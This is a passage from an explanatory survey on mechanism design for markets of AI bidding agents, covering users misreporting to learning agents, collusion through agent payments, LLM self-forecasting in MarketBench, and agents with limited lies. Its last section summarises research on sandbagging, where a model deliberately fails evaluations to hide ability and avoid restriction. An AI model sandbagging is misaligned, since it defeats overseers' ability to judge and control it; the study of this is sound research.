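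The random proposer mechanism avoids this problem by having the platform pick one side at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer uses what it knows about the other side, so the platform doesn't need that knowledge. Hartline reports that, when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, this achieves at least half the gains from trade that the best mechanism for the known distributions would, and at least 37% of all possible gains. Real marketplaces such as eBay work similarly, letting sellers set their own prices or auction terms and taking a percentage.

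In principle, a platform could ask participants to report the distribution as well as their own types. If several participants know the distribution, the platform could check their reports against one another and often get close to the best result. Feng and Hartline consider such schemes fragile and impractical. The gap therefore measures the loss from using truthful mechanisms that ask only for types, and does not refute the revelation principle for a platform that knows the distribution.

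### Robust mechanism design

The revelation gap is part of robust mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when the designer's assumptions about participants are wrong. Bergemann and Morris asked which outcomes a designer can achieve regardless of what participants believe about one another. Carroll studied a seller of several items who knows how a buyer's value for each item is distributed but not how the values are related. If the buyer's value for a set of items is the sum of their individual values, pricing each item separately gives the seller the highest guaranteed revenue.

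The answer depends on which guarantee the designer wants to keep. In an example from Hartline, a seller knows only that a buyer's value is between 1 and an upper limit, here 100.

| Seller's aim | Pricing rule | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest share of the best revenue | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed revenue | Always 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Highest guaranteed share | Random, from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 17.8% | 82.2 |
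| Smallest worst shortfall | Random, from 36.8 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 36.8 |

Hartline prefers the share to a fixed sum for platforms that handle both small and large sales, because a sum that matters in one sale may be trivial in another.

Most of this work relaxes assumptions about beliefs but keeps the revelation principle's other premises. The seller who prices at random, for example, must commit to the lottery and run it honestly, because once it sees that a buyer is eager, it would rather pick a high price. A mechanism that doesn't rely on the usual assumptions about beliefs can still fail on a platform that breaks its promises. Much of the literature also considers only truthful mechanisms, although analyses of the first-price auction are an exception.

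### Direct mechanisms as a benchmark

Defenders of direct mechanisms can point out that the argument against them depends on analyzing them. Analysts need the revelation principle to calculate $\mathrm{SB}(F)$, the benchmark in the revelation gap, and so to show that the random proposer achieves at least half of what the best mechanism for a known distribution would. In some settings, other designs also can't improve on direct mechanisms. For example, VCG is optimal for every distribution if the aim is welfare, bidders have no budget limits and the platform can compute the best allocation.

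Feng and Hartline reply that the best direct mechanism can serve as a benchmark, but it tends to be complex and tied to one environment, and it seldom shows how to build a simple indirect one. They appeal to the end-to-end principle in computer networks, which keeps the shared protocol simple and leaves specialised work to the programs that use it. This principle helped Internet protocols from the 1980s handle the uses of the 2010s. By the same reasoning, a marketplace should have simple, stable rules and let participants adapt to local conditions.

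This moves work from the platform to the participants, who may not do it equally well. Suppose a seller with no costs makes the offer and the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that knows this asks for 0.5 and sells half the time, while one that thinks values go up to 2 asks for 1 and never sells. A large firm's agent may have years of market data, while an occasional seller's agent may have to guess, so a design that relies on participants' knowledge can favour those who already know the most.

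## Should a user tell the truth to the agent that bids for them?

When a user tells an agent what an item is worth and the agent bids, the agent turns a reported type into a message, as the platform does in the proof of the revelation principle. If every agent plays the equilibrium strategy for the type it was given, the proof still applies and no user gains by lying to their agent. But much bidding software learns from experience instead of calculating an equilibrium, and users may then have a reason to lie to it.

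Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat the users' reports as moves in a game one level above the market. Each user gives a report to their agent, and the agents then play the market against one another for $T$ rounds. Let $t_i$ be user $i$'s true type, $r_i$ the report, and $a^k$ the agents' actions in round $k$, which depend on all the reports. The user's payoff is the average over the rounds, judged by the true type:

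$$U_i(t_i;r_1,\dots,r_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}u_i(a^k,t_i)\right].$$

The game is manipulation-free if it is an equilibrium for every user to report $r_i=t_i$.

Even in a truthful market, a user may gain by lying to their agent. Such a market rules out gains from lying only while the others' bids stay the same. A false report to a learning agent changes how it bids over thousands of rounds, and the rivals' agents adapt to those bids in ways that may benefit the user.

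In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two firms make the same product at a cost of 0.5 per unit. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm's agent learns how much to produce. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32, or about 0.031. Its agent would not have found this plan alone, because it learns the best response to the rival's output without accounting for its own influence on that output. When both firms choose their reports strategically, both claim a cost of 0.4 and each earns only 0.02.

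The same thing happens in many other games. Suppose a player has a dominant strategy but would do better by publicly committing to a different one and letting the rival respond. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the player's agent accepts a wide enough range of reports, the player gains by misreporting to it, because the false report serves as the commitment.

### A loser that stops learning

Many of these results concern agents that use multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. The agent keeps a weight for each bid it could make and picks bids with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it works out what each bid would have earned and raises the weights of those that would have done well. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with $k$ actions and $n$ rounds, a well-tuned version has an average regret of at most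 $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ times the largest possible payoff. With 100 bids and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 4% of the largest possible payoff.

In a companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan put two such agents in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items. The users' values are 1 and 0.5 and never change. If both agents bid these values, the first would always win and pay 0.5. In the simulation it did almost always win, but it paid only about 0.27 on average. The learning goes as follows:

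1. At first, both agents bid more or less at random, and the agent with value 0.5 sometimes wins.
2. The agent with value 1 finds that bids below 0.5 sometimes lose auctions that a higher bid would have won at a profit. It soon almost stops making them.
3. The agent with value 0.5 now loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn nothing, so their weights stop changing and it keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

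The winner pays the loser's bid, which would average 0.25 if all bids in that range were equally likely. The actual average is slightly higher because the loser's few early wins came mostly from higher bids and raised the weights on those bids. Neither agent has any regret, since the loser could not have gained by bidding 0.5 and the winner could not have paid less. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the average price stays below the lower value for any two different values. In simulations, they found a similar effect with another learning algorithm and in a version of the auction that sells several ad slots.

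Suppose a user with value 0.4 faces a rival with value 0.5. A user who reports honestly will almost certainly lose. If the user reports 1 instead, the agents behave as in the simulation, and the user wins nearly every item for about 0.27.

| Who bids, and in which auction | User reports 0.4 | User reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves, second-price, with the rival bidding 0.5 | loses, gains 0 | wins at 0.5, loses 0.1 |
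| Learning agents, second-price | loses, gains 0 | wins at about 0.27, gains about 0.13 |
| Learning agents, first-price | loses, gains 0 | wins at about 0.5, loses about 0.1 |

The lie also sends the items to the user who values them less. The rival cannot profit by reporting more than 1 in response, because it would then win at an average price of about 0.5 or more, which is at least what the item is worth to it.

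A user gains even more by reporting a higher value. An agent that believes its user's value is very high almost never bids below the rival's value, so the rival's agent has less chance to learn that higher bids are useful. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value possible and the other can report almost anything low enough to lose. The price is then about half of the losing report. Because the losing report can vary so widely, Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict the seller's revenue.

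### Giving the loser something to learn

Learners do find the truthful bids in some settings. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies bidders whose values are drawn from a distribution and who use "mean-based" learning algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. These algorithms rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. After an initial phase of exploration, they bid truthfully in second-price auctions with high probability.

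Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, attribute the difference to whether the ranking of the bidders changes. If values are redrawn every round, a bidder who lost the last auction may win the next one, so its agent keeps learning which bids are too low. If values are fixed, the same agent always loses. They prove that, with fixed values, the problem affects deterministic truthful auctions in general. The loser's agent never settles on its true value when the winner's agent learns at least as fast. When the loser's agent learns strictly faster, they show that it does settle on its true value in many auctions, including the second-price auction.

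A platform cannot easily control how fast its users' agents learn, but it can add a little randomness to the auction. Suppose in one round out of a hundred, it picks a bidder at random, draws a price at random, and sells at that price if the bid is at least as high. An agent with value 0.5 that bids 0.3 now misses some profitable sales at prices between 0.3 and 0.5, so it learns to bid more. Aggarwal and colleagues show that learners come to bid their true values in any auction where the truthful bid is strictly better than every other bid, and that a platform can turn any truthful auction into one of these with a negligible change to its rules. Once the agents bid the values they were given, a user can no longer get a lower price by lying to their agent.

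Randomising sometimes gives the item to the wrong bidder, but against these learners it can earn strictly more than the second-price auction with a reserve, which Myerson proved optimal for rational bidders. The platform can also randomise only at first, then switch to an ordinary second-price auction. Its total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with honest bidding throughout, then grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, while with a single unchanging auction it grows at least as fast as $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds these are 1,000 and about 32,000, leaving aside constants. The platform must fix the switching date in advance, because a date that depended on the bids would give bidders a new reason to distort them.

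### Paying one's own bid

In a first-price auction, both agents keep learning. The winner's agent has a reason to lower its bid, but if it bids below the loser's reported value, the loser's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid more. The price therefore settles near the lower of the two reported values. For the users, this works like a second-price auction in which their reports are the bids, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy, apart from a loss that vanishes over time.

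The proof requires two users with fixed values, mean-based no-regret agents, small steps between possible bids, and bidding that settles into a single long-run pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from their simulations that the result holds for multiplicative-weights agents even without the last condition. Other no-regret learners can end up in low-price patterns like those Feldman and colleagues described.

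Agents that meet a stricter condition, called no swap regret, avoid those patterns. Such an agent could not have gained by replacing any one of its bids with another every time it made that bid. In a first-price auction, two of these agents reach the same average price as truthful bidders would in a second-price auction. According to Hartline, an opponent who understands an ordinary no-regret learner can sometimes exploit it to earn more than by committing to the best fixed strategy, but cannot do so against a learner with no swap regret.

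This protection can fail when there are several learners. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match an opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent wants them to disagree with each other. The opponent would earn nothing by always making the same choice, because both learners would learn to match it. But the opponent can manipulate the pair by varying the choice, even if each learner has no swap regret.

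First-price rules also no longer ensure that telling the agent the truth is a user's best choice when the platform sells two ad slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, two advertisers each value a click at 1, and both pay what they bid per click. The agents outbid each other in small steps until the top slot costs so much that one of them does better by taking the bottom slot for almost nothing. That agent drops its bid to near zero, and the bids start rising again.

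| Behaviour | First advertiser's gain | Second advertiser's gain | Auctioneer's share of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the auction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning agents, honest reports | 0.52 | 0.52 | 31% |
| Learning agents, strategic reports | 0.83 | 0.50 | 11% |

In the last row, the first advertiser reports the highest value it can and the second reports 0.54. The low report now stops the climb at about 0.27, and the high report leads the second advertiser's agent to bid close to zero almost all the time. The first advertiser gets the top slot for an average of 1/6 per click, and the second gets the bottom slot for nearly nothing.

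Each advertiser would rather be the one that reports a high value, but if both do, both lose money. They therefore have to settle which of them will report a lower value. Kolumbus and Nisan calculated these payoffs from a formula that closely matches their simulations, but they have not proved that the agents must bid this way.

### Agents that pay one another

Users could also let their agents pay other agents outside the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos assume that each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets what their agent will pay the others for each combination of bids. The agents then learn to bid, taking the payments into account.

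In a second-price auction, bribing rival agents costs almost nothing, because losing agents earn nothing anyway. The user with the highest value can have their agent bid that value and pay a tiny amount to every rival agent that bids zero. The user also promises the rivals a very large sum if the user's agent ever bids anything else. The user never has to pay this sum, but the promise makes it too expensive for a rival to pay the agent to bid less. The rivals cannot win at a profit, so their agents learn to bid zero and collect the tiny payments, and the auction price falls to zero. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium for any no-regret learners.

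In a first-price auction, bribery costs more because the losing agent could win whenever the winner's agent bids too low. Suppose the values are again 1 and 0.5. Without payments, the first user gains 0.5 and the second gains nothing. The first user's best strategy is to offer 0.25 whenever the rival's agent bids zero, and the users then gain 0.5625 and 0.25. If the agents bid as in the Nash equilibrium of the game with these payments, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. For two users with mean-based agents, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both users better off and the seller worse off than without payments.

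The first-price auction therefore protects honest reporting but does not prevent this kind of collusion. In two-player games, payments between agents can lead both players to cooperate when each would otherwise act against the other, but in an auction the seller is outside the agreement and bears the cost. The platform may not be able to see the payments, and switching from a second-price to a first-price auction only makes them more expensive.

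### Budgets and spending targets

Many advertisers give their agents a budget or a cost target instead of a value per item. Mehta and Perlroth attributed the popularity of targets to advertisers' distrust of the platform. But even when the auction rules are fixed, advertisers may gain by misstating their budgets or targets.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, study advertisers who want to maximize value within a limit. The paper calls an auction auto-bidding incentive-compatible if every equilibrium that can follow an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium that can follow a false one. Neither the second-price nor the first-price auction meets this standard, whether advertisers report budgets or targets.

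Their example has two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 and second-price auctions for four ad slots, here called A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent bids a fixed multiple of its advertiser's values. If both advertisers are honest, there is an equilibrium with multiples of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 wins A and B, which are worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. Its agent can't afford C as well. Advertiser 2 wins C and D for 35.

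If advertiser 1 reports a budget of only 10, the multiples become 1 and about 0.22. Advertiser 1 then wins A, B and C, which are worth 72.1 to it, and pays 10 in total. Its agent's higher bids raise the combined price of C and D to 50, just above advertiser 2's budget, so advertiser 2 buys only D. Advertiser 2's lower bids make the other slots cheap.

The second set of bids would also be an equilibrium if advertiser 1 honestly reported its budget of 20, so honesty can lead to either outcome. Reporting a budget of 10 rules out the worse outcome, because A and B would cost more than 10 there. Advertiser 1 therefore gains from lying only if honesty would have led to the worse equilibrium.

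Liaw and Zhu (2025) object in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the definition is too strict, because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They suggest comparing worst with worst, as a cautious advertiser might, or best with best. By either comparison, an advertiser with a cost target has no reason to understate it in a second-price auction, though if agents must bid a fixed multiple of their advertisers' values, the proof covers only two advertisers. Liaw and Zhu don't consider overstated targets, which could make the advertiser exceed its true limit. Their theorem also does not cover budgets, and in the example above, understating the budget helps even by the cautious comparison, since it guarantees the better outcome.

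Alimohammadi and colleagues also found conditions that restore the incentive to be honest. With two advertisers, it is enough for their values to be closely aligned across slots, so that they compete hard for all of them. A first-price auction also restores this incentive if every agent has to bid the same multiple of value on every slot. But bidding the same multiple everywhere is not the best strategy in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the restriction by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

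Sometimes no honest report exists, because a budget cannot express everything an advertiser cares about. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) therefore examines how well the market does when advertisers choose their budgets strategically. It measures welfare as the total amount advertisers are willing to pay for what they get. If the platform uses first-price auctions and the agents reach equilibrium, welfare is at least half the optimum when advertisers don't randomise their choices, and at least a quarter when they do or when their preferences are private. The guarantee can shrink in proportion to the number of advertisers if they can set only a maximum bid and not a budget, which would help protect them against unexpectedly high spending.

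### Measuring the temptation to lie

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general condition for when honesty towards an agent pays. Let the agent be a fixed rule $\pi_i$ that turns a report into a bid, and let $B_i$ be the set of bids that some report would produce. Write $U_i(b\mid t_i)$ for the expected payoff from bid $b$ to a user of type $t_i$, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. The within-range regret is

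$$W_i(t_i)=\max_{b\in B_i}U_i(b\mid t_i)-U_i(\pi_i(t_i)\mid t_i).$$

Dube proves that this equals the most the user can gain by misreporting. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the honest report leads to the best bid that any report could produce. The proof is short because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bid from $B_i$.

Suppose an item is worth 200 to a user, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300.

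| Agent's rule | Auction | Expected gain from reporting 200 | Best possible gain from any report | Within-range regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid the report | First-price | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Bid half the report | First-price | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Bid the report | Second-price | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Bid half the report | Second-price | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Always bid 20 | First-price | 12 | 12 | 0 |

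Whether the user should be honest depends on how well the agent's rule fits the auction. An agent can have zero within-range regret and still perform poorly. The agent in the last row ignores its user, so the user gains nothing by lying to it, but it earns 12 when it could have earned 33.3.

Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's results as a case of this theorem. The theorem holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, but a user of a learning agent gains from a lie because the rival's agent reacts to it. The theorem therefore covers learning agents only if each "bid" stands for an entire bidding program, started with a particular value, and the payoff includes how the rival's program responds.

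The theorem also implies that honesty is no longer optimal if a constraint on the agent keeps an honest report from producing the user's best outcome but lets some other report produce it.

In July 2026, Dube tested whether users should tell the truth to their bidding agents, using 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model was told to maximise a client's expected gain in a first-price auction against a rival bid between 0 and 300. Dube then limited the bids without telling the models. Honest reporting was suboptimal for every model, with an average within-range regret between 2.2 and 5.8. Seventeen models had the same figure, 5.79, about 15% of what the best possible bidding would have earned.

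Those 17 models agreed because they all followed the best rule for this auction, which is to bid half the reported value. The regret came from the limit Dube added, so the test shows that the theorem holds when real models bid. It does not show that the models' own safety training gives users a reason to lie. When Dube instead let five of the models choose from a list of permitted bids that included the best one, honesty was optimal for four of them. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually bid too high.

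Within-range regret can be impractical to calculate exactly when there are many possible types, but a platform can estimate it by sampling an agent's bids for different reports. It would have to repeat the estimate whenever an update substantially changed the agent's behaviour. A user who wants to run the same check needs to know what rivals are likely to bid, and a platform that supplies the agent may be the only party with that information.

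## What can an AI agent truthfully report about its user and itself?

An agent can send the platform a false report even when its user is honest and nobody gains from the error. The user may have told the agent too little, or the agent may misjudge its own abilities. In other cases, the agent cannot make the report the platform requires, or can make it only by spending resources. An incentive-compatible mechanism gives participants a reason to report what they know, but it does not help an agent that lacks the information.

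### What a short conversation leaves out

The experiment in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well an agent can represent someone after a brief chat. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they like to read. An agent built on Claude then went onto a trading floor to haggle with other people's agents for a book its user would enjoy. (An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, had agents trade employees' belongings.)

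Each participant also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with the agent's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent put about 18 of them in the wrong order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

The agents traded well, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their users. When Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than changing its instructions did. But if an agent has ranked the books wrongly for its user, negotiating better will only help it get the wrong book.

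Some agents also gave up things they believed their users wanted. In an office book swap described in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, agents told to be tough did slightly better, and some of the more cooperative ones accepted lower-ranked books so that everyone could take one home. This may suit a book swap, but a platform that infers users' preferences from such agents' choices will get them wrong.

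In a second-price auction, a small error in the value an agent reports costs its user much less than a large one. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the user, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. An accurate report gives an expected gain of 25. If the agent reports 120, it wins at a loss when the rival bid is between 100 and 120, which costs the user 1 on average. Reporting 80 also costs 1 on average, because the agent misses a profitable purchase when the rival bid is between 80 and 100. An error of 60 in either direction costs 9.

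### Asking questions during the auction

A longer interview would reduce these errors, but nobody can describe their value for every bundle in a large auction. An alternative is to ask the user only what the auction turns out to need. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, give each bidder a proxy, an agent that questions the bidder while the auction runs:

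1. Each proxy submits bids for the bundles it knows about.
2. The platform finds the best allocation for these bids and sets prices.
3. Each proxy checks whether its user is satisfied with the proposed bundle at its price. If every user is, the auction ends.
4. Otherwise, the proxies of dissatisfied users update their bids, and the process repeats.

An older type of proxy, which does not use a language model, can ask the user only what a bundle is worth and whether they would prefer a different one at current prices. Suppose the user would prefer an apple, a banana and a strawberry, worth $6 together. The proxy asks what the bundle is worth without the banana and learns that it is still $6, so it drops the banana. Removing either of the other fruits lowers the value, so the proxy bids $6 for the apple and the strawberry. If there are 20 items and the user cares about five such bundles, the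 proxy may need to ask 100 questions about values and five about preferences.

A proxy that uses a language model can start with an open question. If the user replies that they only like red fruit, the proxy learns something about many bundles at once. It then estimates the value of bundles it hasn't asked about and reports only 75% of each estimate, so that the user is less likely to overpay. The best of these proxies reached approximately efficient allocations with up to five times fewer questions than the older type. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) also found better allocations with less effort for participants in problems such as assigning students to courses. It recommends careful study before anyone uses the method in practice.

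The bidders in Huang and colleagues' experiments were language models answering from short written descriptions of a person's tastes. Real people may give vaguer answers or change their minds. The researchers also assumed honest answers, although the auction prices a bundle at the value the proxy has reported. A user who answers fully and honestly may therefore pay everything the bundle is worth to them, which gives them a reason to understate its value to their own proxy.

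### Values that change with the prompt

Asking more questions helps only if the answers are stable. A language model might value the same item at 80 after one prompt and 120 after another. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) concludes that standard truthful auctions, including VCG, fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt, and proposes obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead.

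Whether VCG fails here depends on whose value counts. If the item is worth 80 to the user regardless of the prompt, no report is ever better for the user than 80, so truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy. An agent that reports 120 has made the same kind of mistake as one that was given too little information. The mistake can hurt the user and send the item to the wrong bidder.

Incentive compatibility compares the payoffs from two reports using a single fixed type $t_i$. If the agent's own valuation counts as its type and the mechanism can change that valuation through the wording of its request, there is no fixed type to use in the comparison, and the incentive guarantee is in doubt. The proof of the revelation principle also fails, because it requires the platform to work out from a reported value how the agent would have behaved in the old mechanism, where the agent might have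 had a different value.

A seller could exploit an agent whose bid depends on how a message is worded. Suppose the words "last chance to buy" raise an agent's bid from 80 to 120 in a second-price auction, and the only rival bids 100. The agent wins and pays 100. Without those words, the rival would have won and paid 80. An ascending auction may not solve this, because the agent reads a new message at every price. Its obviously dominant strategy helps participants who know their value but find it hard to reason about the rules. If the agent's value is unstable, the user could set a numerical limit and have ordinary software enforce it.

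### Forecasting success and cost

An agent that sells its work has to report on itself. Porter and colleagues' payment rule, which pays workers for success and fines them for failure, assumes that workers know their own chances of success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested this assumption with six language models on 93 software tasks, all real problems reported in open-source projects. Before attempting a task, each model estimated its chance of solving it in one try and how many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) it would need.

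| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
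| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The six models succeeded about equally often, but their predicted chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models' predictions were more accurate than using each model's average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

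Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. A model receives a payment if it succeeds and a $2 penalty if it fails. With a token cost of $c$ and a stated chance of success $p$, it breaks even at a payment of

$$b^*=\frac{c+2(1-p)}{p}.$$

The buyer's limit is drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the model's bid is no higher than the limit, the model gets the job and is paid the limit. Because the bid does not affect the payment, a model with accurate forecasts would do best to bid $b^*$.

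The forecasts had a large effect on which agent won. Ignoring token costs, a forecast of a 92.9% chance of success leads to a bid of $0.15, which wins about 85% of the time, while a forecast of 63.2% leads to a bid of $1.16, which never wins. GPT-5.2 won only when its forecast was higher than usual, although at its actual success rate it would have bid $0.48. It earned about $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if its forecasts had correctly identified which tasks it could solve.

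Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its results and forecasts on the other tasks, which helped a little. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79%. But the models still had to work out which tasks they would fail, and their forecasts remained slightly worse than predicting the average success rate for every task. Average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task.

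Some of the error may come from the question, because a model's chance of success depends on its environment and budget. The success rates are from runs in which models could execute code, see test results and revise their work. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% in this environment but only 48% in a simpler one, even with two attempts. A forecast of 63% would be too low for the first environment and too high for the simpler one. With a different setup and a longer time limit, GPT-5.2 solved 70% of the same tasks but used 321 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million in the simpler environment. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually report their chance of success at each budget, instead of a single chance and cost.

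The six models also bid for the 50 tasks in a live system. They solved 29 tasks in the first run and 23 in the second, compared with 27 when a single model assigned tasks to the others. With so much variation between runs, these results don't show that either method is better. In the second run, Gemini's aggressive bids won it tasks that other models might have handled better.

Porter and colleagues' rule gives workers a reason to report their best guess, but the platform can still pick the wrong worker if a guess is bad. In their example, worker C has a 90% chance of success and offers an expected total value of 129. If C sincerely estimates its chance at 70%, it appears to offer only 87, and the platform picks B, who offers 110. If worker A wins because it sincerely overestimates its chance, the fine meant to deter lying makes it lose as much on average as if it had lied.

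Fradkin and Krishnan recommend that platforms weigh each bid by a quality score, based on the accuracy of the agent's past forecasts, its reputation on similar tasks and how often its work passes independent checks. The platform then no longer depends entirely on what agents know about themselves, but it needs a record for each agent, and an old record may mislead once the operator changes the agent's model or tools.

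### Reports that some agents cannot make

The revelation principle assumes that every participant can send any message. In 1986, Green and Laffont studied what happens when a participant's type limits the lies it can tell. Suppose translation agents have a true score of 60, 70 or 80 on a test, and special preparation can raise a score by 10 points, up to a maximum of 80. An agent at 60 can pose as a 70, and an agent at 70 can pose as an 80, but an agent at 60 cannot pose as an 80. Every agent wants to be on the platform's approved list, but the platform wants to approve only those with a true score of 70 or 80.

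If the platform admits everyone who scores at least 70, the agents at 60 will prepare for the test and get in. If it requires 80, the agents at 70 will prepare and get in, while the agents at 60 cannot reach 80. The higher requirement admits the right agents, but only because the agents at 70 misrepresent their ability. No truthful rule can do this, because it would have to admit an agent that honestly reports 70, and an agent at 60 would then report 70 too.

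Green and Laffont's condition rules out such cases. Let $M(t)$ be the set of types that type $t$ can claim to be, including itself. The condition is that

$$t'\in M(t)\ \text{and}\ t''\in M(t')\quad\text{imply}\quad t''\in M(t).$$

The condition requires that if one type can pose as a second, and the second as a third, then the first can also pose as the third. When it holds, the designer can again consider only truthful mechanisms. Without it, the proof by simulation can fail. Under the old rule, an agent at 70 presented a score of 80. A direct mechanism that imitates this rule treats a report of 70 as a score of 80, so an agent at 60 that reports 70 benefits from a score it could not have presented itself.

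Sometimes an agent can lie, but only at a cost. Kephart and Conitzer extended Green and Laffont's condition to such reporting costs in 2016. Suppose a place on the list is worth 10 to every agent. An agent whose true score is 60 can report 70 at a cost of 8 or 80 at a cost of 12, and an agent whose true score is 70 can report 80 at a cost of 5. If the platform requires a score of 80, the agents at 70 lie for a net gain of 5, and those at 60 stay out because lying would cost them more than the place is worth. If the platform instead admits everyone who reports at least 70, the agents at 70 can report truthfully, but those at 60 now lie to get in, for a net gain of 2.

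A fee solves the problem in this example. If the platform charges 5 to anyone who reports 70 and nothing to those who report 80, an agent at 60 would have to spend at least 12 to get in, which is more than the place is worth. The agents at 70 can now report honestly and still gain 5, and the platform collects what they would otherwise have spent on preparation. But if the platform cannot charge fees, it may have to choose between a mechanism that gets honest reports and one that admits the right agents.

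### Hiding ability without being able to fake it

An agent can fail some tests on purpose but cannot pass them without the ability they measure. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that a version of the revelation principle holds when agents can understate their abilities but not overstate them. They rank one type above another if it can back up every claim the other can. An agent that can translate both contracts and medical records can pose as one that translates only contracts, but not the reverse. This ranking satisfies Green and Laffont's condition, because an agent that can pass all of another type's tests can also pass those of any type ranked below that other type.

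Their agents act as well as report, so the direct mechanism has more steps than usual:

1. The agent reports a type whose claims it can back up.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan that says what to do in response to each thing the agent might learn.
3. The agent privately learns something about the situation and chooses an action.
4. The agent's reward depends on its report, its action and the true situation.

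Any outcome that a more complicated mechanism of this kind can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by one in which the agent reports honestly and follows the recommendation. The rewards must also deter an agent from combining a false report with disobedience, such as pretending to be weak and then using the abilities it concealed.

The platform still has to give strong agents a reason not to hide their strength. Suppose a job costs a strong agent 20 and a weak one 60. If the platform pays each agent its cost, the strong agent will fail the test on purpose, collect 60 and gain 40. To hire both types and keep them honest, the platform must pay the strong agent at least 60 too. Weak agents can't pose as strong ones, so the platform can safely offer better terms for harder work to agents that pass the test.

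Bergemann and colleagues apply this to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. In their example, a designer uses the evaluation to decide which actions to permit, and the model may be biased towards actions that the designer doesn't want. If more capable models are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew each model's ability and bias, because it can give more freedom to models that prove more capable. If more capable models are more biased, the designer would want to restrict them more tightly, so they would hide their ability. The designer can then do no better than permit the same actions for every model.

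The theorem assumes that agents know their own types, which MarketBench's results make doubtful. But Bergemann and colleagues count test scores and track records as reports, and an agent can take a test without being able to predict its score. The theorem also assumes that nobody can fake ability, which may be harder to satisfy. An agent trained on similar questions might score slightly above its real level, as in the translation example, and Green and Laffont's condition could then fail. An operator could also pass the test with an expensive model and do the work with a cheap one, unless the platform checks which model it is hiring. The theory is also static, as the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem points out, so it does not cover how often a platform should retest agents whose abilities change with each update.

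## How do language-model agents behave under different market rules?

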